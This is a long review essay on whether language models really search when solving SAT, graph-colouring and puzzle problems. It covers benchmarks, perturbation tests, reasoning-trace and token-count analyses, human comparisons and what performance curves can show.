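Llama 3.3 evidently didn't reach its correct verdicts by a method that would work on any version of the formula. It may have recognised a famous impossible problem from its usual layout. Verma tested this with satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole problems. Llama 3.3 wrongly called nine of 48 unsatisfiable, compared with one of 48 random formulas of the same size and density. The resemblance had some effect, but if it were enough to trigger the answer, Llama 3.3 should have been wrong about far more than nine.

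Five base formulas is a small sample. The 15 versions of each formula are not independent, and even a drop on all five formulas gives a p-value of 0.0625 on a two-sided sign test. Llama 3.3's drops are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the result may not hold for other formulas or models.

### A contradiction made of two-variable clauses

Es-sebbani and colleagues ran a broader set of tests in February 2026. They chose 2-SAT because its formulas can be drawn as an implication graph, which shows why a formula has no solution. Each clause becomes two arrows, so x ∨ y gives "x false → y true" and "y false → x true". The contradictory chains described earlier appear as paths from a variable's "true" to its "false" and back.

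One of their examples has five variables and six clauses. Retold as rules for a party, it looks like this:

| Rule | Arrow that matters |
|---|---|
| Ann or Bob stays away (or both) | Ann comes → Bob stays away |
| Bob or Cal comes (or both) | Bob stays away → Cal comes |
| Cal or Ann stays away (or both) | Cal comes → Ann stays away |
| Ann or Dee comes (or both) | Ann stays away → Dee comes |
| Dee or Eli stays away (or both) | Dee comes → Eli stays away |
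| Eli or Ann comes (or both) | Eli stays away → Ann comes |

If Ann comes, the first three rules imply that she stays away. If she stays away, the last three imply that she comes. No guest list satisfies all six rules, but dropping any one of them would make a valid list possible. A model that overlooks a single rule can therefore find a list that seems to work.

Es-sebbani and colleagues wrote five generators, each of which creates a different structure:

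- ImplicationCycle builds unsatisfiable formulas from a cycle like Ann's. The tester chooses how long it is and where it turns back.
- EquivalenceCore leaves f variables free and ties every other variable to one of them, as always equal or always opposite. The formula has 2^f solutions.
- Backbone freezes some variables, using pairs such as x ∨ a and x ∨ ¬a, which together force x to be true. The other clauses are easy, because giving all their variables the same value satisfies them.
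- MonoBridge has one group of variables whose clauses ask for at least one of two to be true, and another group whose clauses ask for at least one of two to be false. A single clause, ¬p ∨ q, links the groups.
- The last generator takes any formula and adds a copy of it with new variable names.

### Saying "satisfiable" without a solution

They tested seven open models with 15 to 120 billion parameters. For each setting they generated ten formulas and worded each in six ways, which gave 60 prompts. The table shows three of the models. Each cell gives the percentage of correct verdicts, then the percentage of valid witnesses.

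| Formulas | Clauses | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-Next 80B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquivalenceCore | 50 | 93.3 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 8.3 | 100 / 8.3 |
| Backbone | 100 | 100 / 50.0 | 98.3 / 73.3 | 100 / 83.3 |
| MonoBridge | 100 | 100 / 1.7 | 91.7 / 23.3 | 100 / 53.3 |
| MonoBridge | 200 | 98.3 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 16.7 | 73.3 / 23.3 |
| ImplicationCycle (unsatisfiable) | 100 | 20.0 / – | 76.7 / – | 40.0 / – |

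Llama scored high on the satisfiable formulas mostly because it tends to answer "satisfiable". Qwen3-Next's answers did depend on the formula, since it also recognised 76.7% of the long cycles. However, it often failed to produce a solution to formulas it had correctly called satisfiable.

MonoBridge formulas don't require a search, because making every variable in the first group true, and every variable in the second group false except q, always satisfies them. But the witnesses for the largest formulas have about 200 values, so some failures may be mistakes in writing them out.

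On the cycles, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 91.7% at five clauses to 56.7% at 50 and 40.0% at 100. Rare oversights could roughly account for this decline, since a model that independently missed each clause with probability 1% would miss none in 95%, 61% and 37% of cycles of those lengths. At 20 clauses, however, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy was 93.3%, higher than the 82% this error rate would predict.

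Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the output limit on 30.5% of its attempts, and these counted as wrong. Qwen3-Next hit it on 1.3%, and gpt-oss never did.

Es-sebbani and colleagues found that how a cycle was split into two halves had no clear effect on difficulty across all sizes. At 75 clauses, however, balanced cycles were harder than lopsided ones, which have one long half and one short. The researchers had expected lopsided cycles to be the hardest, and they suggest that a short half is easier to trace. But refuting the formula requires both halves, and the total number of arrows is the same wherever the cycle turns back.

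### Shuffled, padded and copied

Clause order made a statistically significant difference for all four basic generators. Shuffling the clauses lowered accuracy on Backbone formulas, as one would expect if models make more errors when related clauses are far apart. But shuffling raised accuracy on EquivalenceCore formulas, so those errors can't be the only reason order mattered. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that neighbouring clauses in the original order had led models to settle too early on a wrong structure.

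Moving only the bridge clause in MonoBridge had no significant effect. Models often restated the conditions as an unordered list before they started, which would make the position of one clause unimportant.

The next test added filler clauses, which used new variables unrelated to the rest of the formula. Adding 25 filler clauses to 75 original ones lowered accuracy on Backbone and MonoBridge, and adding 30 to 20 original ones lowered it on EquivalenceCore. Filler had no significant effect on ImplicationCycle. Longer text alone could explain the drops. But at a fixed total length, the kind of clause also mattered, since EquivalenceCore formulas with 20 original and 30 filler clauses could be easier than those with 50 original clauses.

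Es-sebbani and colleagues list renaming among their tests but give no result for renaming alone. Their closest test took Backbone formulas with 50 clauses and added a copy of each under new names, making 100 clauses. These can be solved by solving one half and translating the answer to the other. The models did significantly worse than on the original 50 clauses, and about as badly as on 100 distinct ones. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition. A model that misses the repetition does extra work, but it could still solve both halves correctly, as a simple solver would.

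### The same conditions in other words

Accuracy was similar across fixed templates about teams, doors or party guests, which is some evidence that the models didn't depend on one particular story. Accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model instead turned each clause into a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, with detective stories the hardest.

Some of those stories may have changed the problem. An automatic check confirmed which two characters each paragraph was about and what it stated about each, but not whether the paragraph meant "at least one of these is true" rather than "both are". If 1% of paragraphs contained an error, about 40% of 50-paragraph stories would encode a different formula. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the difficulty of reading the stories and an unknown number of faulty translations.

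Zhao and colleagues avoided this risk in SATQuest by using fixed rules to write every format. All the models they tested in 2025 did best in mathematical notation, followed by the bare format that solvers read. They did worst on the two cookie stories, one about what makes each person happy and the other about what makes them unhappy. OpenAI's o3-mini was fairly stable across the four formats. DeepSeek R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, lost 9% and 10% when they had to find witnesses in the solver format instead of mathematical notation.

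That last result is more informative than the drop on stories, because the solver format has no distracting detail. It writes x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ as "1 -2 3 0", where the zero marks the end of the clause. R1 and QwQ often worked directly on these numbers and misinterpreted them. The ordinary models GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 sometimes rewrote the clauses in mathematical notation first, and their accuracy was lower overall but varied less between formats. So a model can have a workable method but fail to convert the problem into the form where it uses that method best.

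Hazra and colleagues saw something similar in R1. Its search was more orderly on bare formulas than on the menu puzzle, where it struggled to turn people's likes and dislikes into clauses. They based this on reading R1's output rather than comparing its accuracy on the two versions.

### When the unfamiliar version looks familiar

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) compared textbook problems with versions that people are less likely to have written about. It used graph colouring, the travelling salesman problem and the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each problem also appeared as three everyday scenarios, or "costumes". In one costume for graph colouring, a host must divide guests among as few birthday parties as possible while keeping former couples apart.

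They also inverted the rule for graph colouring, so that *unlinked* points, instead of linked ones, could not share a colour. To keep the answer the same, they linked every pair of points that had been unlinked and unlinked every pair that had been linked. Suppose the original links are 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. Giving points 1 and 2 one colour and points 3 and 4 another solves the problem. The inverted problem has the links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and the same colouring solves it. But a model that reads "unlinked" as "linked" will give 1 and 3 the same colour, which the new rule forbids.

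The table shows the percentage of graph-colouring problems that models solved with the fewest possible colours. The prompt included one worked example with its reasoning, and the graphs had only four to nine points.

| Model | Textbook | Costumes (average) | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 55.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, not in thinking mode | 54.7 | 53.3 | 10.7 |

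Costumes had little effect on two of the models here, but inversion sharply lowered accuracy for all three. GPT-4o went from solving 60% of the problems to solving one in 150, a drop that ordinary slips probably don't explain. It most likely kept following the familiar rule, though the scores alone can't confirm this. On the knapsack problem, inversion lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 4.7 points.

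GPT-4o was still sensitive to how a problem was presented when it only had to write code that passed the problem to a solver. It solved 56.0% of the textbook colouring problems this way, but only 12.2% of the costumed ones. Since the solver did the search, the difference must come from how GPT-4o turned the description into code or reported the result.

Reasoning models held up better. R1 and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode showed no systematic drop, but their scores still varied widely between versions and fell by more than 20 points on some costumes. Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that models still depend heavily on their training data. The inverted colouring results support this well for the three models above, but the evidence about reasoning models is more mixed.

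### Translating formulas into other problems

Zhang and colleagues made a more drastic change by translating their 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover and three-dimensional packing problems. In vertex cover, the task is to decide whether k points in a network are enough to touch every link.

In the standard translation, each variable becomes two linked points, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause becomes a triangle, with each corner linked to one of the three values that would satisfy the clause. A cover must include at least one end of every link, so it needs at least one point from each pair and two from each triangle. The translation sets k to the total of these minimums. A cover of size k therefore leaves out one corner of every triangle, so it must include the value at the other end of that corner's link, which satisfies the clause. A cover of size k exists exactly when the formula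 has a solution.

Most models gave the same verdict on the formula and its translation for over 80% of instances. Across all models combined, the verdicts matched on 75.3% of instances for vertex cover and 80.2% for packing. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the models use stable decision rules across representations.

A stable rule can still be a bad one. A model that calls everything satisfiable agrees with itself 100% of the time and is wrong about half of these instances. Agreement can be high even if the model answers at random. If it says "satisfiable" with probability p each time, its two verdicts match with probability

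$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 82% when p is 0.9. To match 75.3% of the time, it would only need to say "satisfiable" on about 86% of occasions. Many of these models had a strong bias of this kind on the original formulas, so the agreement rates are roughly what bias alone could produce.

The disagreements are more useful, because when two verdicts differ exactly one of them is right. For vertex cover, that was the verdict on the formula in 73% of cases and the verdict on the network in 27%. Where the verdicts agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the disagreements account for the entire difference in accuracy:

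$$24.7\% \times (0.73 - 0.27) \approx 11 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The same calculation for packing, where the split was 53% to 47%, gives a difference of about one point.

GPT-5 was one of the few models that did well on small vertex cover problems, so its results are better evidence about reasoning than those of the biased models. With 25 variables, it judged both members correctly for about 27% of the vertex cover pairs, compared with 79% of the original formula pairs. Its ability didn't fully carry over, but the translation also makes the problem much longer. Under the standard rules, a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses becomes a network of 320 points and 565 links. GPT-5 would have to keep track of about four times as many entries, so a model that reasoned the same way about both versions and made errors at the same rate would also do worse on the network.

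## Do reasoning traces and token counts settle the matter?

When two models score the same, their answers can't show whether they used the same method. A search leaves a record of guesses, contradictions and reversals, and it takes longer on some problems than on others. Judging a problem by its number of clauses leaves no such record and doesn't vary in this way. Researchers have therefore read what models write before they answer and counted the tokens. Both kinds of evidence help, but neither settles the matter, because an orderly trace may have little to do with the answer that follows it, and a longer problem takes more tokens whether or not the model searches.

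### Two wrong answers to one formula

Hazra and colleagues show how DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o each worked through the same ten-variable formula. The formula has a solution, but both models called it unsatisfiable, so they would get the same accuracy score on it.

GPT-4o went through the clauses in order, setting variables as needed to satisfy each one. When it reached the 18th clause, ¬x₁₀ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₄, it had already set x₁₀ to true and x₅ and x₄ to false, which made the clause false. It did not revise those values and concluded that no solution existed. Hazra and colleagues call this a greedy search without backtracking.

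R1 began by checking for clauses with only one variable and for variables that always appear with the same sign, since either would give it a safe first assignment. It then counted how often each variable appeared and started guessing values. Before making x₆ true, it worked out what that would require. Later, with x₄ and x₆ true and x₂ false, one clause required x₁ to be true and another required it to be false. R1 identified the contradiction, went back and made x₆ false instead, as a solver might.

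R1 also made mistakes. At one point x₁₀ was false, which already satisfied the 18th clause, but R1 missed this and concluded that the clause forced x₅ to be true. Such a false deduction can rule out real solutions. After backtracking, R1 sometimes used a value it should have cleared. It also stopped before finishing the search. Elsewhere it considered only 47 of 48 clauses.

These steps are better evidence than phrases such as "let me check", because a reader can compare each one with the formula. But Hazra and colleagues selected the examples and annotated them by hand, so the examples show that R1 could search this way in early 2025 but not how often it did.

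### Checking the solutions inside a trace

Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote out several complete solutions to a puzzle before giving its final answer. Shojaee and colleagues used a simulator to check each one and record where it appeared in the trace and which move first broke a rule.

On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then wrote incorrect ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the incorrect attempts mostly came first. On the largest, it never wrote a correct solution. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, later attempts tended to be worse than earlier ones. With five to seven disks, later attempts tended to be slightly better, and with eight or more, nearly all attempts failed.

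The improvement on medium-sized puzzles could mean that Claude learned from its failed attempts. It could also arise if Claude made unrelated attempts and stopped when it recognised a correct one, because the correct attempt would then always come last. On easy puzzles, Claude continued after finding a solution, whereas a solver would have stopped. The simulator checked only complete attempts, so its results can't show how Claude got from one to the next.

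### Does a model write more on harder problems?

A model that searches should write more tokens when the search is longer. Four studies have compared token counts with some measure of difficulty, and their results seem to conflict.

| Study | Reasoning model | Measure of difficulty | Tokens as difficulty rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | clauses per variable | rise, then stay high |
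| Lin and colleagues | o1-preview | conflicts in the solver Z3 | rise, then level off |
| Shojaee and colleagues | o3-mini, R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | puzzle size | rise, then fall |
| Verma | Nemotron 3 Ultra | conflicts in the solver Glucose | no consistent change |

Hazra and colleagues interpret R1's longer output in the hard region as extended reasoning. But R1 also wrote at length beyond the phase transition, where formulas get easier for a solver. They attribute this to R1 trying several strategies before concluding that a formula had no solution. Formula length may also matter, since a ten-variable formula at a density of 8 takes nearly twice as long to check as one near the transition.

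Lin and colleagues found a relationship closer to what a search would produce. On logic grids with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. The count levelled off above 30 conflicts, which they suggest may be the limit of the model's capacity. But larger grids also have more clues and more cells to fill, so comparing puzzles of the same size would help show whether conflicts matter on their own. o1-preview also usually wrote more when it was wrong than when it was right.

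In the Apple study, the drop in tokens near the collapse was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude, and the models were mostly well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues see the drop as a sign of a limit on how far these models' reasoning can scale. But the Tower of Hanoi needs no search, so the early rise in tokens on that puzzle may largely reflect longer lists of moves. If so, a model that stopped writing out these lists would use fewer tokens for reasons unrelated to search.

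Verma's test separates search from length better than the other three. It uses the ladder and expander formulas described earlier, which are similar in length, but a solver runs into very different numbers of conflicts on them. Verma registered the plan in advance. Among the ordinary models, Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders, and neither of the others wrote clearly more on expanders. This is unsurprising because, judging by their verdicts, these models seemed to be mostly guessing.

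Nvidia's reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra is a better test. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, even though expanders take a solver more effort. Among the expanders alone, token counts rose with solver conflicts (a correlation of 0.33), but the correlation fell to −0.01 once Verma allowed for the length of the formula. In a second run, with larger formulas and twice the token limit, Nemotron wrote somewhat more on expanders, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.17).

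A model's own report of how much it searched can't replace a measurement. Zhang and colleagues had models report how many guesses they made, and the numbers did not match a solver's. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a marked increase in guesses, but its verdicts did not follow the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable formulas.

### Runs that hit the token limit

Among the unsatisfiable formulas, Nemotron wrote the most on the dense random ones, which were the easiest for the solver. All 28 of its runs on them that gave a readable verdict reached the 16,384-token limit, and only 3.6% of the verdicts were correct. These runs don't show how many tokens the model would have used without a limit, so Verma treats the correlation between token count and solver effort as unmeasurable for this family, not as absent.

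Runs that hit a token limit also distort average token counts. Suppose a model needs 10,000 tokens for every easy formula. For hard formulas, it needs 8,000 half the time and 30,000 the other half. The table shows how many tokens it would appear to use on average under a limit of 16,384.

| Treatment of runs that hit the limit | Easy formulas | Hard formulas |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 19,000 |
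| Count them as 16,384 | 10,000 | 12,192 |
| Leave them out | 10,000 | 8,000 |

Leaving out runs that hit the token limit makes the hard formulas appear to take fewer tokens than the easy ones. A limit can also flatten a rising curve, so a plateau like o1-preview's is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs were cut short.

Verma left these runs out. The registered plan was to identify them by a flag from the company hosting the model, but the flag never appeared, even on runs that reached the limit. After seeing the data, Verma instead excluded every run that used at least 95% of the allowance, which removed 45 of 171 runs.

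The exclusions probably don't explain why Nemotron wrote more on ladders. Its medians cover 53 of 60 expanders and 48 of 60 ladders, leaving out runs that hit the limit or gave no readable verdict. If all the excluded runs were long, including them would probably raise the ladder median more, because more ladder runs were excluded.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trace has to make sense to be useful. They trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had learned from. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid.

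The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n it has discovered, A\* calculates

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total and adds that cell's neighbours to its list. Each entry in the trace gives a cell and these two distances, so a program can check every step.

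Some models learned from correct A\* traces. Others learned from swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the A\* trace of a different maze. Another model learned from paths alone. The table shows the percentage of new mazes of the same type that each model solved.

| Traces in training | Mazes without loops | Mazes that may have loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | not reported |
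| Correct | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| Swapped | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces did at least as well as those trained on correct traces, even though none of their correct paths came after a valid search of the maze. Traces of either kind helped, since the model trained without them solved only 10% of the mazes. The swapped-trace models must have found the path by some computation that their traces did not describe. Writing extra tokens may have made that computation possible. Valmeekam and colleagues think the benefit comes from the consistency of the traces, because training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone.

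Reinforcement learning then weakened the connection between trace and answer in one of the models with correct traces. Its accuracy on mazes that may have loops rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that if traces were meaningful, every correct answer would follow a valid trace. This standard is too strict, because a single wrong entry makes a trace of thousands of tokens invalid, and people often reach the right answer despite a slip in their rough work. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model with correct traces did come with a valid trace.

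However, a constant rate of slips doesn't fully explain the invalid traces. Another model learned from traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes that needed traces in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the share was 51.8%. Taking the middle of each range as typical, the share would have been about 78% if the risk of error were the same for every token.

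The maze models also show how token counts can mislead. On mazes without loops, the type it had trained on, one model's trace lengths ranked the mazes in nearly the same order as A\*'s did (a correlation of 0.98). On mazes that may have loops, the correlation was 0.02. When tested on 100 grids with no walls in the way, the model solved five and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Trace length can therefore track difficulty closely on familiar problems only. The same might be true of o1-preview on logic grids, a well-known type of puzzle.

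### Do large models' traces mean anything?

Many of the same researchers apply these results to large models in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They argue that training usually rewards only the final answer, not whether the trace accurately records how the model reached it. A model trained on human writing may still produce text that looks like human working. In support, they cite a study by Li and colleagues in which a language model improved substantially after training on traces with largely incorrect mathematical steps.

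Kambhampati and colleagues also question whether longer traces mean better reasoning. They argue that R1's training method spread the reward for a correct answer evenly over all the tokens, which encourages longer output whether or not it helps. DeepSeek had taken the growing length of R1's output during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

Other researchers find the traces more informative. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in R1's output, and Gandhi and colleagues say that behaviours such as checking and backtracking make models more accurate. Korbak and colleagues want developers to keep traces readable so that people can monitor what models do, though they call this opportunity "fragile". Kambhampati and colleagues object that much of the evidence is qualitative and doesn't connect the content of a trace to the answer. They accept that traces can have a meaning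 people understand, but think users shouldn't rely on it.

The maze results support that caution, but they don't show that R1's traces are meaningless. The swapped-trace models had learned to write about the wrong maze, whereas R1's printed traces refer to the actual clauses, and many of its deductions follow from them. A complete and valid refutation in a trace proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, however the model arrived at its verdict.

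Reading a trace can't settle whether it produced the verdict, but a tester could test this by changing one value partway through and letting the model continue. If the model was using the trace to search, its later deductions should change to fit the new value. The verdict should usually stay the same if the trace played no part in producing it.

Evidence from inside the model would be more direct. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism and give as an example *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which investigates which steps in a trace influence the model. For a constraint problem, researchers could search a model's internal activity for a record of which variables it has set, then alter that record and see whether the model's deductions change. This requires access to the model's internals. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and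 Anthropic do not show even the actual traces of their leading models, so detailed studies by outsiders depend largely on open models such as R1.

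## Which conclusions about reasoning does a performance curve support?

Researchers have used the shape of a performance curve as evidence both for and against reasoning in language models. But different methods can produce the same curve, and a single method can produce several.

### Two methods, one curve

A hypothetical model searches like a solver, gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and gives a wrong final answer if it makes any mistake. If it needs 20 steps for formulas at low density, 700 near the phase transition and 50 at high density, its accuracy will be about 98% (0.999²⁰), 50% (0.999⁷⁰⁰) and 95% (0.999⁵⁰), respectively.

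A second model counts the clauses per variable and, without searching, gives whichever verdict is more common at that density. If 98% of the low-density formulas are satisfiable, half of those near the transition are, and 95% of the high-density ones are unsatisfiable, this model also scores 98%, 50% and 95%.

Testing both models on more formulas of the same kind won't tell them apart, because their expected scores are identical. The tester has to measure something on which the two methods differ. Except in the last row, the table assumes that formulas take the searcher the same number of steps as before.

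| Measurement | Searcher | Density reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the few unsatisfiable formulas at low density | 98% | 0% |
| Valid witnesses for long satisfiable formulas at low density | 98% | close to 0% |
| Matched pairs near the transition, both verdicts right | 25% | 0% |
| Accuracy on formulas near the transition that need only 100 steps | 90% | 50% |

The searcher's curve also changes shape as it becomes more reliable, even though its method stays the same:

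| Accuracy per step | Low density (20 steps) | Transition (700 steps) | High density (50 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 50% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 93% | 99.5% |

The top row looks like a collapse, the middle row looks like a dip, and the bottom row is nearly flat. Someone who took a collapse to mean no reasoning and a flat curve to mean reasoning would reach opposite conclusions about the same procedure.

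### People dip too

Hazra and colleagues treat a dip in performance near the transition as a sign that a model struggles when it can no longer rely on statistical cues. If that were the only cause of such dips, people who work through the conditions shouldn't show one.

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) gave 24 people 64 3-SAT formulas each. Every clause appeared as a light bulb with three switches, and participants had to decide whether some setting of the variables would light all the bulbs. They had 110 seconds and 20 clicks per formula, then answered yes or no, and they earned money for correct answers. Each formula had only five variables, so there were 32 possible assignments. Half of the formulas were near the transition, at 4.8 clauses per variable, and the rest were at 2 or 7.

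Participants were right 87% of the time on average. Their odds of being right were about a fifth as high near the transition as elsewhere, which would fit accuracies of roughly 80% and 95%. Accuracy did not clearly differ between low and high density, so the curve was easy-hard-easy. Franco and colleagues found a similar dip when another group decided whether a route through 20 cities could be shorter than a given limit, and in earlier data on a six-item knapsack problem.

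People also did better on formulas with more solutions, as did the ordinary models tested by Hazra and colleagues. People spent about 39 seconds less on low-density formulas than on those near the transition, but about 8 seconds more on high-density ones, which had more clauses to read. DeepSeek R1's token counts similarly rose towards the transition and then stayed high, so that plateau isn't evidence against search.

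People made different errors from most language models, though. They did worse on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas than on unsatisfiable ones, whereas most biased models call too many formulas satisfiable. We would expect the human pattern if people look for a solution, run out of time and answer "no". *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* reports a separate knapsack experiment in which participants answered "yes" in 50% of trials on average, so they had no strong overall bias.

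Franco and colleagues also argue that people ruled out many combinations at once rather than just trying them at random. A random searcher should find all unsatisfiable problems about equally hard, but people did better on those that were further from having a solution. The evidence is stronger for routes, where this measure of distance explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between problems, than for 3-SAT, where it explained only 17%.

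*How Humans Solve Complex Problems* found that people solved the optimization version of the knapsack problem less often when they had to choose more items by search before a simple greedy rule could fill the rest of the knapsack. Because the need for more search can lower people's accuracy, a dip in the language models' accuracy alone can't rule out that they were searching, though the study doesn't show that they were.

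### Two readings of a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues concluded from their puzzle experiments that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". The argument seems reasonable on its face, because someone who knows the general rule for the Tower of Hanoi can apply it to ten disks as well as to five.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue instead that models often know what to do but make mistakes while doing it. They tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn the tester names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models in their initial test got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when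 it answered without intermediate reasoning.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For s = 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. Reasoning models did much better on the running totals. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

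The experiment is good evidence that a model can fail on a long task even when it has the complete plan. It is less informative about 3-SAT, where a model also has to decide which values to try.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step also fell over time, partly because ordinary models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. They showed this by inserting wrong totals into the history. That effect can't explain why, in the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, since it had no previous mistakes to react to. The Apple result remains some of the best support for the view that the model lacked a general procedure.

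### Models that searched and still collapsed

A model can carry out a real search on small problems and still lack a general procedure. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh et al., 2024) provides a clear example.

They first proved that a transformer can decide 3-SAT by writing out a search. Each token it writes records a guess, a forced value or a step back, and one pass through the network compares the current values with every clause at once. For any limit on variables and clauses, there is a seven-layer transformer that decides every formula within it. The proof allows up to p·2ᵖ⁺¹ steps for p variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables, but the formulas they tested took at most 8p·2^(0.08p), which is fewer than 500 for 20.

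Pan and colleagues then built the network, setting its weights directly instead of training it. It correctly decided all 102,000 test formulas, which had 4 to 20 variables and densities near the transition. The basic design of language models therefore doesn't prevent them from solving formulas of the size Hazra and colleagues used. But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will produce them.

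The researchers trained small transformers on half a million formulas with worked searches. Some models were trained on formulas with 6–10 variables and others on formulas with 11–15. On new formulas in the same size range, at least 99.1% of their verdicts were correct, even on pairs of formulas that differed in a single sign. Every step of the written search was valid in 86–99% of cases, depending on the kinds of formula used for training and testing. On larger formulas, accuracy fell drastically.

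Clause density can't explain the high scores, because all the formulas had nearly the same density. The models had very likely learned to search, as Pan and colleagues conclude, but only for formulas of the sizes they were trained on. Their accuracy collapsed on larger formulas, which is evidence that they lacked a general procedure but not that they were guessing on smaller ones. These were small models trained for one task, so large language models may generalise better.

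### When is a flat curve impressive?

Hazra and colleagues found that R1's accuracy stayed roughly constant as solutions became scarcer, and they compared R1 to a classical solver. A flat curve like this is better evidence of reasoning than a dip, but how much better depends on what the model had to produce. R1 had to find the solutions. If the task had been only to say whether each problem was satisfiable, a model that always answered "satisfiable" would also have had a flat curve.

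R1's accuracy was flat but below 100%, which is a little odd. If it made errors at a constant rate as it searched, it should have failed more often when solutions were rare and took longer to find. Most of its errors may have come from misreading clauses. Formulas with at most ten variables may also have required too little search for the difference to show.

Flat curves will become more common as models improve, because the gap between scores on easy and hard formulas shrinks as the error rate falls. At 99.999% accuracy per step, the toy searcher would score 99.3% even on the 700-step formulas. A tester would then need larger formulas to see whether difficulty still affected the score.

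### What a high score rules out

A high score is weak evidence of reasoning if a much simpler method could also produce it. At low density, a model can score well on verdicts by always answering "satisfiable", as most of the models tested by Zhang and colleagues nearly always did.

Witnesses for long formulas are much harder to produce cheaply. Take a satisfiable formula with 50 variables and 210 clauses. A random assignment satisfies all 210 clauses with probability

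$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{210} \approx 7 \times 10^{-13},$$

or about once in 10¹² tries. Setting every variable to match its more common sign works better, but by a rough estimate it would still succeed only about three times in a million. A model that regularly finds valid witnesses for such formulas must be doing some kind of search.

A model could find a solution without searching systematically. It could start with a poor assignment and keep changing variables in the clauses that fail until every clause is satisfied. This method can never prove that a formula has no solution. The tester also has to make sure that the model had no solver available and that the generator didn't build the formula around a hidden solution in a way that leaves clues.

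### Why one success can outweigh many failures

Suppose a tester is unsure whether a model searches or just tallies signs, and that on 210-clause formulas like the one above, a searcher would find a witness half the time and a tally three times in a million. A single valid witness is more than 150,000 times as likely to come from the searcher as from the tally. A failure is only about twice as likely from the tally, so it would take about 17 failures to offset the evidence from one success.

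Even that gives the failures too much weight, because it treats them as independent. A token limit, a confusing prompt or a misread format could cause all 17. Successes can also share a cause, such as access to a solver, but a tester can usually rule that out in advance.

This asymmetry depends on the tester asking for a witness. In the toy comparison, both models give the correct verdict half the time near the transition, so a correct verdict there provides no evidence about which model the tester has.

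The asymmetry also applies only to the question of whether a model *can* search. Someone who wants to use the model to schedule shifts needs to know how often it gets the schedule right, so failures count as much as successes.

### Proofs of open problems

AI systems had much more dramatic successes in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results on long-standing open problems, including new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model then wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

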